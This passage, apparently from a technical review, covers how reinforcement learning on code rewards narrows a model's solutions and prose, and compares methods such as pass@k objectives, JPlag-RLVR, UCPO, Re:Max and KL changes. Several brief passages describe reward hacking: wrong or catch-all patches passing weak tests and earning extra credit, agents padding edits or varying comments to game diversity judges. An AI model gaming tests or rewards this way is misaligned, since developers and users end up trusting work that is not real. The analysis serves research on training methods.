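| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 62.8% | 62.5% | 6 | 5 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 62.8% | 62.2% | 7 | 5 |

The smallest model lost about twice as many problems as it gained, and it also did worse on the two other code benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter models barely changed. Some of the gains and losses in every row are due to luck. If a model solves a problem once in 2,048 attempts on average, a batch of that size has only a 63% chance of containing a success. With two batches from the same unchanged model, there is a 47% chance that one contains a success and the other doesn't. Luck should produce about as many gains as losses, and the two are nearly equal in the larger models. If each change in the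 smallest model were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 10 would occur about 7% of the time.

These figures are a limited measure of variety because Wu and colleagues treat all correct solutions to a problem as one. A model that could once solve a problem in ten ways and now solves it in one would count as unchanged. The stable results for the larger models are evidence against a large loss of ability, but they don't show that the models kept their alternative solutions. The losses in the smallest model could come from reduced variety or from a decline in skill on rare problem types.

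### A protocol for measuring narrowing

None of the published comparisons covered here measures narrowing in an agent that edits software repositories. Le Bronnec and colleagues say it is unclear whether the pattern they report holds for such agents. A developer could test this with the following procedure.

The developer should first sample programs for the same tasks from the model before and after training, with the same prompt, tools and temperature. Temperature matters because raising it from 1 to 2 increased the JPlag diversity of a trained 4-billion-parameter model from 0.297 to 0.417, an increase more than twice the average effect of training. Sampling the untrained model twice shows how much the scores vary by chance, and training more than once shows whether the result is specific to one run. The developer should also test several versions saved during training, since the one with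 the best pass@k may not be typical.

A measure of variety should count only correct attempts, judged by stricter tests than those used for the reward. Otherwise a wrong patch that passes the tests counts as an additional solution, and an agent that learns to avoid it appears to lose variety. The comparison should also use the same number of correct attempts from before and after training. If the agent fixes the configuration reader in 16 of 64 attempts before training and in 56 afterwards, the developer can compare the 16 with random samples of 16 from the 56. The developer has to leave out tasks with too few successes before or after training, and should report how many, because this excludes the hardest tasks.

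The comparison needs one measure of how the code is written and another of how it solves the problem. JPlag diversity can measure how the code is written. An agent's attempts share almost all of the repository's code, so the tool should compare only the functions the agent changed. To measure how the code solves the problem, the developer can sort the fixes by approach and compute pairwise correct-mode diversity. Every correct fix for an ordinary bug should produce the same result, so the fixes can't be sorted by output as in ModeBench's Python task. The categories have to describe the fix itself, such as an explicit check in the reader, a rewritten loop, or a change in the function that calls the reader. Writing the categories down before looking at the trained model's patches prevents the results from influencing them.

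Finally, people should read a sample of patch pairs, without knowing which model wrote them, and judge whether the patches in each pair take the same approach. The sample should include pairs that JPlag rates as similar and pairs it rates as different, so that readers can catch false matches and missed ones. If JPlag diversity falls while the mix of approaches stays the same, the agent has probably become more uniform in style. If one approach has replaced the others, the change may be an improvement, so the developer should check whether that approach is more reliable on stricter tests.

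## Rewarding a wider range of correct solutions

A developer whose model has narrowed to one kind of solution may not need to fix this. Variety helps mainly when the model makes several attempts at a task and something picks the best one. Suppose that adding an explicit check fixes 70% of a project's bugs and rewriting the loop fixes 60%, and that the failures are unrelated. A policy that always adds the check solves 70% of the bugs, however many attempts it makes. Picking an approach at random for each attempt solves 65% with one attempt and 76.5% with two, while trying each approach once solves 88%.

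To get this benefit, the developer also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt. For example, when Together AI selected one of DeepSWE's sixteen attempts at each issue, it sometimes chose a failed attempt even though another had solved the issue.

Variety also helps an agent keep succeeding when its environment changes, for instance when a library drops a function that the usual solution calls. Lochab and colleagues prove that if a change disables a limited number of correct solutions, a policy that was equally likely to produce each correct solution has the highest worst-case success rate.

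However, a team usually wants all its configuration readers to handle errors the same way, and a model that writes them in four styles makes more work for reviewers. d'Aliberti and colleagues add that having more solution modes is not inherently better, because an unusual solution may be risky or costly even if it passes.

### Pass@k objectives

Ordinary training reinforces every passing attempt. A pass@k objective rewards a group of k attempts if at least one passes, and it credits an attempt only if the group would have failed without it. Le Bronnec and colleagues tested two such objectives on code. The simpler one, from Tang and colleagues, starts from the advantage

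$$A_i=\max_j r_j-\max_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

If one of four attempts passes, that attempt has an advantage of 1 and the other three have 0. If two pass, removing either one still leaves a success, so all four have an advantage of 0. (The experiments used a centred version of this formula.)

PKPO, from Walder and Karkhanis, allows groups larger than k. It applies the same rule to every subset of k attempts and averages the results. With eight attempts and k = 4, there are 70 subsets. A lone passing attempt belongs to 35 of them, so its advantage is 0.5. If two attempts pass, each is the only success in 20 subsets and gets 0.29. If four pass, each gets 0.06, and if six or more pass, all get 0.

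Neither formula accounts for differences between programs, so two passing attempts get the same credit whether they are identical or completely different. These objectives preserve variety only indirectly, by shrinking the updates on tasks the policy already solves, where ordinary training would keep reducing variety.

This also explains why pass@k rewards can lower pass@1. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the slope of pass@k with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, while the slope of pass@1 is always 1. With k = 10, the slope is 3.9 when $p$ is 0.1 but only 0.02 when $p$ is 0.5. Training therefore gives almost no weight to a task once half of the attempts succeed, although a user who runs the agent once will still see it fail half the time.

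The table adds these objectives to the earlier problem-by-problem comparison of three models before and after training on short programs. The last row is for a method that penalises similar programs.

| Training objective | Mean change in pass@1 | Comparisons in which pass@1 fell | Mean change in pass@100 | Mean change in JPlag diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +9.5 points | 13.5% | +10.6 points | −0.046 |
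| Pass@k | +4.5 points | 29.6% | +12.4 points | +0.123 |
| PKPO | +7.2 points | 26.7% | +15.5 points | +0.083 |
| JPlag-RLVR | +16.4 points | 28.7% | +17.3 points | +0.298 |

Pass@k training lowered pass@1 in 29.6% of comparisons, more than twice as often as training on correctness alone. This may be partly because the pass@k runs sampled 10 attempts per problem, while the others sampled 32. But PKPO also sampled 32, and it lowered pass@1 almost as often. In one case, pass@k training did worse even on pass@k, the measure it is meant to improve. On the contest problems in TACO-Cobalt, Qwen3-8B reached a pass@100 of 54.1% with pass@k training and 58.5% with training on correctness alone. Its pass@1 was also lower, at 15.8% compared with 29.2%.

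A different pass@k method had a similar drawback in mathematics. Lochab and colleagues report that, compared with GRPO, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average pass@64 from 74.8% to 77.9% but lowered pass@1 from 41.8% to 35.1%.

### A penalty on near-duplicate programs

Le Bronnec and colleagues developed JPlag-RLVR, which rewards variety directly. It adds the group's JPlag diversity, multiplied by a coefficient λ, to the usual reward for passing programs. It credits each program with the difference it makes to the group's diversity.

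Suppose programs A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.4, which gives a diversity of 0.4. Without C, only the near-duplicates A and B remain, and the diversity falls to 0.1, so C gets a credit of +0.3. The diversity would be 0.6 without A and 0.5 without B, so A gets −0.2 and B gets −0.1. Credits are smaller in large groups. If 31 of 32 programs are identical and the last has a similarity of 0.4 to each of them, that last program gets only about +0.04 before multiplication by λ.

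With this method, Qwen3-8B reached a pass@1 of 90.0% on MBPP and a JPlag diversity of 0.927, compared with 79.1% and 0.305 when trained on correctness alone. The gains were much smaller on contest problems. Over five training runs, Qwen3-4B averaged a pass@1 of 89.8% on MBPP, compared with 72.3% when trained on correctness alone. On TACO-Cobalt, it averaged 26.5% compared with 25.2%, a difference within the normal spread between runs, though pass@10 improved from 40.8% to 46.7%.

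A bonus for variety raises pass@1 on MBPP by a surprising amount. In a separate comparison on the same exercises, a bonus for using different words, which a model could earn by renaming variables, raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from 75.1% to 86.5%. Much of the gain may therefore not depend on finding different approaches. Varied attempts may help because they are less likely to all pass or all fail, so more problems continue to provide a training signal. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in general, left both accuracy and diversity almost unchanged.

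Some of the programs solve the same exercise in substantially different ways. For an exercise that asks whether any subset of a list adds up to a target, one program builds a set of reachable sums, another fills in a table of true and false values, and a third searches recursively. A diversity of 0.927 means that two programs have an average similarity of only 0.07. When Le Bronnec and colleagues grouped programs with a similarity above 0.7, Qwen3-8B's correct programs formed the equivalent of 81 equally large groups per exercise, compared with 17 after training on correctness alone. But few beginners' exercises have 81 substantially different solutions, so many of these programs probably arrange the same steps differently. Padding is an unlikely explanation, because the programs didn't become noticeably longer.

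The bonus also rewards failed programs for being different. When the team trained a model on the bonus alone, diversity rose quickly and correctness collapsed.

### Giving rarer correct solutions more weight

Other methods reward only the passing attempts but divide the credit among them differently. Suppose four of eight attempts at the configuration reader pass, three with the explicit check and one with the rewritten loop. GRPO gives each of the four an advantage of +1.00, so the check receives three times as much reinforcement as the loop.

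Uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, divides the same total according to the weights

$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/q_i}{\sum_j 1/q_j},$$

where $n$ is the number of passing attempts, $q_i$ is attempt $i$'s share of their combined probability, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. If $q$ is 0.3 for each attempt with the check and 0.1 for the one with the loop, then $\tau$ = 0.5 gives weights of about 0.21 and 0.375. The advantages become +0.83 for each check and +1.50 for the loop. The check still receives more in total, but the ratio has fallen from 3 to 1.67.

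The published results cover only mathematics. In three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, UCPO raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. Pass@1 fell by 2 points in the smallest model and hardly changed in the other two. The largest gain on any one benchmark was 13.3 points, or four problems out of thirty, for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME competition. An average measure of how many different equations appeared in correct solutions rose from 0.182 to 0.215.

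UCPO may work less well for code because $q$ depends on the probability of the exact text rather than of the approach. Each extra token lowers that probability, so unless the implementation corrects for length, a wordy version of the explicit check could count as rarer than a short rewritten loop.

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, instead divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Each attempt with the check then scores 1/(3/8) = 2.67 and the attempt with the loop scores 1/(1/8) = 8, so both approaches total 8. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +0.26 for each check, +2.32 for the loop and −0.77 for each failure.

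The correction can be strong enough to discourage correct code. If five attempts use the check, one uses the loop and two fail, each attempt that uses the check scores 1.6, below the group's average of 2. Training then makes the check less likely, though it discourages the failures more.

The method also requires a rule for which programs count as the same outcome. If programs count as the same only when their text is identical, and no two match, each has a share of 1/8 and the method changes nothing.

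Sinha and colleagues tested the method on molecule design and on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with many valid answers, but not on a coding benchmark. On HypoSpace's causal problems, samples from the model trained with this method covered 43.9% of the valid answers, compared with 16.0% for GRPO. But 43.9% was the best result from the 15 combinations of group size and scaling limit that they tried, and the lowest was 17.6%.

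GX-Chen and colleagues designed mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) for training with a KL penalty. Under that penalty, the best policy keeps the reference model's preference for one correct solution over another, and a suitable difference in reward can cancel that preference. For two solutions to be equally likely, they need the same value of

$$R(y)+\beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

MARA therefore gives extra reward to good solutions that the reference model rarely writes, so that training favours them as much as good solutions that the model writes often. If the reference model writes the check twice as often as the loop and β is 0.05, the loop needs an extra reward of 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035.

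GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, its correction shrinks to zero along with β, so it does not help a developer who has dropped the penalty. In practice, training may also stop well short of the optimum the formula describes.

### Replaying one example of each solution

Reweighting can help a rare solution only when the policy happens to sample it. Re:Max, from d'Aliberti and colleagues, avoids this problem by storing the first passing example of every solution mode found for each training task. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, it trains the model to reproduce the stored examples, by minimising

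$$-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c\in B}\frac{\ln\pi(e_c)}{|e_c|},$$

where $B$ is the set of stored modes for the task, $e_c$ is the example of mode $c$, and $|e_c|$ is its length in tokens. Every mode counts equally, however often the policy finds it.

This makes a large difference in the simple softmax policy. Suppose training has stored the check and the loop, and the loop's probability has fallen to 0.001. At a success rate of 60%, an ordinary gradient step raises the loop's logit by 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004. Ignoring the division by length, a replay step of the same size raises it by 0.5 − 0.001 = 0.499.

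The experiments used the ModeBench tasks and models of up to 3 billion parameters. On the harder graph-colouring problems, adding replay raised the effective number of modes from 1.04 to 1.55 for Dr. GRPO and from 1.13 to 1.48 for MaxRL. Averaged over the five kinds of task, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with Re:Max had a pass@8 score 90% higher than one trained with Dr. GRPO, and 1.9 times as many effective modes. Part of that difference may come from MaxRL, which Re:Max uses in place of Dr. GRPO.

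Practising each mode equally also helped on the graph problems. Compared with replaying modes in proportion to how often the policy had found them, it produced about 0.6 more modes per problem and raised pass@8 by 6.6 points.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested whether the extra modes were useful. They took eight answers to a problem, removed one of the options that the task had allowed, such as a colour, and checked the answers again. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that was still valid.

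Replay can preserve only correct solutions that the model has already sampled. On ModeBench's Python task, where the starting model already gave varied answers, an ordinary KL penalty worked better than replay.

### Changing the KL penalty

The standard KL penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, so a solution that the policy has almost stopped writing barely affects it. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two fixes and the policy has moved to 99.9% and 0.1%. The standard divergence is 0.69, almost the highest it can reach in this example. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead, is 2.76 and keeps growing as the second fix becomes rarer.

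In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a training method, DPH-RL, on this idea. Before training, they sampled eight answers per task from the starting model. On tasks it already solved in at least six or seven of the eight, depending on the model, the model only rehearsed its original correct answers during training. On the other tasks, it received ordinary rewards without any penalty.

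They tested the method on mathematics and on writing SQL queries. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced the following results on Bird, an SQL benchmark. The DPH-RL rows use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL.

| Training | Single most likely answer correct | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| DPH-RL | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| DPH-RL, both rehearsal and rewards on all tasks | 57.4% | 76.6% |

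DPH-RL beat GRPO on both measures but didn't fully restore the untrained model's pass@16. Rehearsing every task restored it but eliminated the gain in single-answer accuracy.

GX-Chen and colleagues warn that a forward KL penalty doesn't guarantee that the best policy covers every good solution. Their analysis combines the penalty and the reward on the same task, whereas DPH-RL mostly applies them to different tasks, which may be why it can still help. *SAGE* (2026) objects that weakening the pull toward the reference model often destabilises training and leads to reward hacking or lower pass@1. The SQL results show no such drop in pass@1.

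### How rewards for variety can go wrong

Weak tests are more harmful when rare solutions earn extra reward. Suppose one attempt in eight uses the catch-all error handler and the tests accept it. Inverse probability scaling gives that patch a score of 8. If Re:Max counts the handler as a separate mode, it stores the handler and trains the model on it as often as on the proper fix. Developers who add either method need stricter tests.

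Superficial variation is harder to prevent in code than in ModeBench's tasks, where a program can identify the mode exactly. A designer could use a language model to judge whether two patches take the same approach. d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that such judges add computation for every answer and make the measured diversity depend on the judge. Training would also reward any difference that the judge mistakes for a new approach. If the judge reads comments, for example, an agent could be rewarded for describing the same fix in several ways. Removing comments before judging would prevent this, and people could sort a sample of patches by approach to find other differences that mislead the judge.

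The methods also differ in how much computation they add. UCPO adds almost none, because it reuses probabilities for attempts that the training program has already sampled. Comparing every pair in a group of 32 programs takes 496 JPlag comparisons per task, which is manageable for a plagiarism detector but would take much more computation if each comparison required a call to a large model. Re:Max needs no extra attempts but adds a training update on up to 16 stored examples per task.

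None of the experiments with these methods involved an agent editing a software repository, where variety is harder to define. An agent can run entirely different commands in two attempts and submit the same patch, so a bonus for varied transcripts could encourage aimless exploration. Rewarding varied patches instead could encourage unrelated edits. Together AI's agents that kept editing files at random after finding a fix would have scored well under either scheme. A safer design would consider only patches that pass, compare only the functions that matter to the fix, and limit which files an agent may change.

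Small groups also make it hard to measure how rare a solution is. With eight attempts per task, a solution that the policy writes 2% of the time makes up either none of the group or at least 12.5% of it, so methods that rely on group frequencies can correct for rarity only roughly.

### Matching the method to the model's use

If an agent's first patch goes straight to a reviewer, training on correctness alone is the sensible default. A pass@k objective would lower the single-attempt accuracy that the reviewer depends on. If the team has a preferred style, the developer can put it in the prompt or reward it with a small quality bonus for passing attempts.

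PKPO is a reasonable choice if the product runs several attempts and has reliable tests to choose among them, with k set to the number of attempts users will run. It beat the simpler pass@k objective on average pass@1 and average pass@100 in the code experiments. JPlag-RLVR did even better on short exercises, but a developer should confirm the gain on real tasks and read some of the generated programs.

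Two options that need no retraining are worth trying first. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 increased a trained 4-billion-parameter model's pass@100 on MBPP from 90.0% to 92.4%, but lowered its pass@1. Using two different models can also help, because they tend to settle on different answers. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that combining answers from two models covered more solution modes than either model did alone.

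If the model is meant to offer people real alternatives, such as three designs for a new module, the developer first needs a reliable way to tell the designs apart. Replay is then the best-supported choice for designs the model has already found, although the evidence for it comes from small models and artificial tasks.

Rehearsing a model's original correct answers looks promising for preserving skills that the new training doesn't cover. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on SQL alone and tested it on a set of mathematics benchmarks, allowing several attempts per problem. Its average score was 60.4% before training, 61.0% after training with rehearsal, and 52.4% after GRPO.

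## Effects on writing and format outside code

Rewarding a model for code can affect its performance on unrelated tasks. Training a Llama model with GRPO on SQL alone lowered its mathematics scores. Rewards for code might also affect prose. A model trained heavily on code and other checkable tasks might, for example, give every cover letter the same structure.

Formulaic letters could have other causes, though. The developer may have concentrated on code and given writing little attention. Or the model may have learned to write similar letters at a different stage of training, from worked examples or human preferences. Changing the code reward would help only if that reward had affected the model's prose.

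### OpenAI and the writing of GPT-5.2

In January 2026, someone at a developer event asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes him as replying, "I think we just screwed that up." He said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that it sometimes neglected other things because its bandwidth was limited.

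Altman described a choice of priorities, which fits the neglect explanation. He didn't say that rewards for code had damaged the writing. He hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5 and said that even coding models should write well, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two skills. TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* reports the same remark without adding independent evidence. The complaints were also that individual answers were hard to read, whereas formulaic writing is noticeable only when someone compares many answers.

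### Three lines of Olmo 3 models

Researchers can study open models more closely because they can test a copy from each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks that included code, mathematics, summaries and stories. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Their main measure is the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings, which is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing.

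The versions belong to three lines that share one base model:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked examples with written-out reasoning, all produced by two other models. It then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally from verifiable rewards.
- **Instruct** went through the same three stages, but its worked examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning.
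- **RL-Zero** skipped the worked examples and preference pairs and went straight to reinforcement learning. Separate versions learned from rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions, and a general set of tasks.

The table shows how much each stage changed the average diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Worked examples | Preference pairs | Verifiable rewards | Remaining diversity |
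|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety in Think and Instruct came before any automatic check supplied a reward. Those figures alone could understate the effect of verifiable rewards, because little variety was left by the final stage. But RL-Zero started with all of the base model's variety and kept 93% of it.

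Karouzos and colleagues also wanted to separate the effects of the training method from those of the data. Think and Instruct used the same methods in the same order, but preference training removed far more variety from Instruct, so the method alone can't explain where the loss occurs. The paper recommends drawing examples from more than two models, because two are a narrow source.

These results don't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the training method. Instruct started from the Think model that had already learned from worked examples, not from the base model, so its figure of −38 combines Think's large loss with a partial recovery. No experiment kept the data fixed and changed only the method. The design therefore doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that data composition determines the collapse, only the weaker claim, also in the paper, that the two vary together.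 Both lines ended with about the same diversity despite their different data.

The researchers then stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, to test whether that format was making the answers alike. They report that diversity didn't recover on any task. But in their detailed figures, diversity doubled on summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Suppressing the reasoning also made news summaries much worse, so some of the extra variety in the Reddit summaries may have come from poor summaries. For stories, diversity rose only from 0.199 to 0.245.

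Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but 83% remained on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. The same calculation can't be done for stories, because they have no correct answers.

### Prose after training on code rewards alone

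The RL-Zero version trained only on code comes closest to a direct test of whether a code reward makes prose less diverse. The table compares the diversity of its output with that of other versions. The last column averages the published figures for eight tasks: three kinds of summary, two sets of instructions, stories, and two sets of conversational or contested questions.

| Version | Stories | Open-ended instructions | Average of eight tasks |
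|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 0.319 | 0.379 |
| RL-Zero, code | 0.533 | 0.178 | 0.321 |
| RL-Zero, code, longer training | 0.539 | 0.314 | 0.355 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.543 | 0.309 | 0.356 |
| RL-Zero, general | 0.523 | 0.155 | 0.314 |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 0.146 | 0.144 |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 0.113 | 0.130 |

Code rewards left the variety of the stories almost unchanged. Their quality apparently didn't change much either, since a judge model preferred the RL-Zero stories to the base model's about half the time. It preferred the final Think and Instruct stories more than 97% of the time, although those were much more like one another. Think's stories also used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, so measuring vocabulary alone would not have shown the loss of variety.

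The results on open-ended instructions do not suggest that code rewards steadily narrow a model's prose. One version's score fell from 0.319 to 0.178 after code training, but the version trained longer on code scored 0.314, when a steady effect should have lowered it further. The version with general rewards fell to 0.155, lower than either. The Vendi score of the version that fell to 0.178 dropped only from 2.2 to 2.1.

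Karouzos and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail rewards for code narrow a model more than other rewards do. They base this on results over all 15 tasks, where RL-Zero kept 88% of the base model's diversity with code rewards and 99% with instruction-following rewards. The results for prose don't clearly support this conclusion, since the general rewards reduced diversity slightly more than the code rewards did. The models were also small and trained on about 105,000 prompts each, so a frontier developer's much longer training could have effects that don't appear here.

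### How stories become flatter

Formulaic writing can also show in how stories develop, not only in similar meanings. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of 3,353 human stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*, and compared its continuations after each training stage with the original text.

One measure is how unevenly a story moves between topics. The researchers computed the distance in meaning between each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. Distances of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 0.87, because the story lingers and then jumps. Distances of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give 0. Another measure is how much the writing style varies from story to story, relative to the human authors. The results for the *New Yorker* stories were:

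| Writer | Unevenness of topic changes | Variation in style |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| After worked examples | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| After preference pairs | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.081 | 0.52 |

The paper describes a progressive loss across the stages, but the stage with verifiable rewards added almost nothing to that loss on either measure. The final model also wrote much calmer stories, with about 7.5% of sentences expressing conflict, compared with about 20% in the human authors' stories and 47% in the base model's.

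The base model received only the story's opening, while the later versions received it in a chat message with an instruction to continue. The difference between the base model and the next version therefore reflects the prompt as well as the training. No readers rated the stories, and Li and colleagues say they can't identify which data or rewards caused the changes.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a reason to suspect preference training of making writing less varied. It found that stories became more alike in their emotional arcs and types of opening, even when the training method was supposed to preserve diversity, which researchers usually judge by vocabulary or embeddings. Its preliminary diagnosis is reward hacking of preferences implicit in the training signal. For instance, if people slightly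 prefer stories that open with a description of the weather, training could make nearly every story open that way.

### Chat templates

A prompt's format can make a model's answers more alike without further training. Chat models receive each request inside a template that marks who is speaking and where each turn begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-trained models the same requests with and without their templates. Answers varied more without the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task, including all 15 that involved completing a story. For Llama-3-8B, removing the template raised the average distance between answers to one set of story prompts from 0.19 to 0.38.

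In another test, the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times. With the template, nearly all the headlines were about science. Without it, they also covered subjects such as sport, health and politics. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones restored little of the variety. Even plain labels for the user and the assistant led to less variety than a bare instruction.

The weights were the same in both conditions, so the template acts as a cue for habits the model learned earlier. Yun and colleagues suggest that models associate the template with the style of their training examples. Comparing a base model without a template to a coding model with one would therefore overstate the effect of the code rewards. Models followed instructions and solved mathematics problems better when the format matched their training, so removing the template isn't a simple remedy.

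### Formats already present in pretraining

Reinforcement learning can also make a model use a format from its pretraining data more often. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining small models from scratch, so that they knew exactly which formats each model had seen. The pretraining data included three collections of solved mathematics problems. One gave solutions as short Python programs, another as code in a different style, and the third in words. They then trained the models on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer in any format.

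Within one pass through the problems, the models were writing almost entirely in one format, which wasn't always the one they had used most at the start. One model with 150 million parameters initially used the second code style for 62% of its answers and short Python programs for 28%, but the Python programs came to dominate. When the pretraining data contained twice as much of the second style, that style dominated instead, even though its answers were initially less accurate.

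Usually the most accurate format became dominant. The feedback loop behind narrowing can explain this, since a format that passes more often earns more reinforcement. But the larger model, with 1 billion parameters, moved toward explanations in words, which were initially its rarest format and less accurate than its Python programs. Treating solutions as separate, each with a fixed success rate, can't explain that shift. The model may have learned to solve problems in words more easily during training.

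Training also standardised details that had no bearing on the reward. During reinforcement learning, a model that had seen only short Python programs settled on one kind of quotation mark for the description at the top of each program. A model trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001 wrote only Python. Raising the coefficient to 0.01 preserved some answers in words, and accuracy on single attempts stayed about the same.

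Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found a similar shift in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It often solved mathematics problems by writing Python in its answer, although it could not run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% before reinforcement learning to more than 90% afterwards. The share rose even when the rewards had nothing to do with correctness. Random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers.

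*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the clip term in GRPO, which can favour behaviour that is already common. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the usual limit of 1.2 times its earlier value, because probabilities never exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Random rewards raise and lower the probabilities of both tokens, but the upper limit restricts only the rare one.

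Other researchers dispute what the accuracy gains mean. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced them in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but random rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. The Qwen model had therefore probably seen many of the problems in pretraining. A third explanation in the review is that the gains come from the strength of the model and that the clipping bias is too small to matter. The review considers the question open.

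Rewards do not always increase the use of code. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), true rewards on logic puzzles made Qwen2.5-7B use less code, while random rewards had no clear effect. A Llama model almost never used code before or after training. The paper also cites a finding by Shao and colleagues that true rewards reduce code use in mathematics. That seems to conflict with the rise to over 90%, unless the two findings refer to different training stages or models.

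These experiments show that a reward can make a model use one of its formats by default on the tasks it trains on. None of them tested whether the format then appears in essays or emails.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles and found that its reasoning habits also changed in mathematics. Reinforcement learning made the model solve more problems within 32 attempts, but it less often proposed a hypothesis or went back to try another approach. Adding a bonus for unusual correct solutions restored steps in which the model recovered from mistakes. A checkable reward can therefore change how a model works on problems it never trained on. But puzzles and mathematics call for similar reasoning, so a code reward might have much less effect on a short story.

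### A direct test of code rewards on prose

A direct experiment would start with one model that has already learned from worked examples and preferences, as commercial models usually have before they train on code rewards. The researcher would train several copies of it on the same programming tasks for the same number of updates. Half the copies would receive rewards based on ordinary test results. For the other half, the researcher would shuffle the rewards within each group of attempts, so if two of eight attempts pass, two attempts chosen at random receive the reward. Both halves would see similar amounts of code and receive rewards of the same size, but only the first half would learn from the tests.

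The experiment also needs a baseline copy of the model that gets no further training, because even random rewards can strengthen a model's common habits. Another set of copies should train on the real code rewards plus a fixed amount of writing practice. If their prose matches the baseline's and their code improves as much as it does with code rewards alone, developers can keep code training from changing a model's prose by adding writing practice.

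Every copy should answer the same prose requests with the same template and temperature. The requests might include cover letters, explanations, emails and stories, none of them from the training data. Readers who don't know which copy wrote each text would then compare single texts for quality. They would also read sets of perhaps eight answers to one request and judge how formulaic each set is, because a reader who sees only one good letter can't tell whether the model uses the same plan for every letter.

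If the copies trained on real test results write more formulaic sets than both the untouched copy and the copies trained on shuffled rewards, the effects of the code reward have spread to prose. If all the copies are equally formulaic and the base model is less so, an earlier training stage is the more likely cause. Detecting a small effect, such as readers preferring one kind of copy 55% of the time, takes about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of success.

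Each kind of training also needs several runs. The two Olmo models trained on code differed so much on open-ended instructions that a researcher with only one of them could have reached the opposite conclusion about code rewards. The checkpoints are public, so before anyone pays for new training, readers who don't know which model wrote each response could compare those two models' responses with the base model's.
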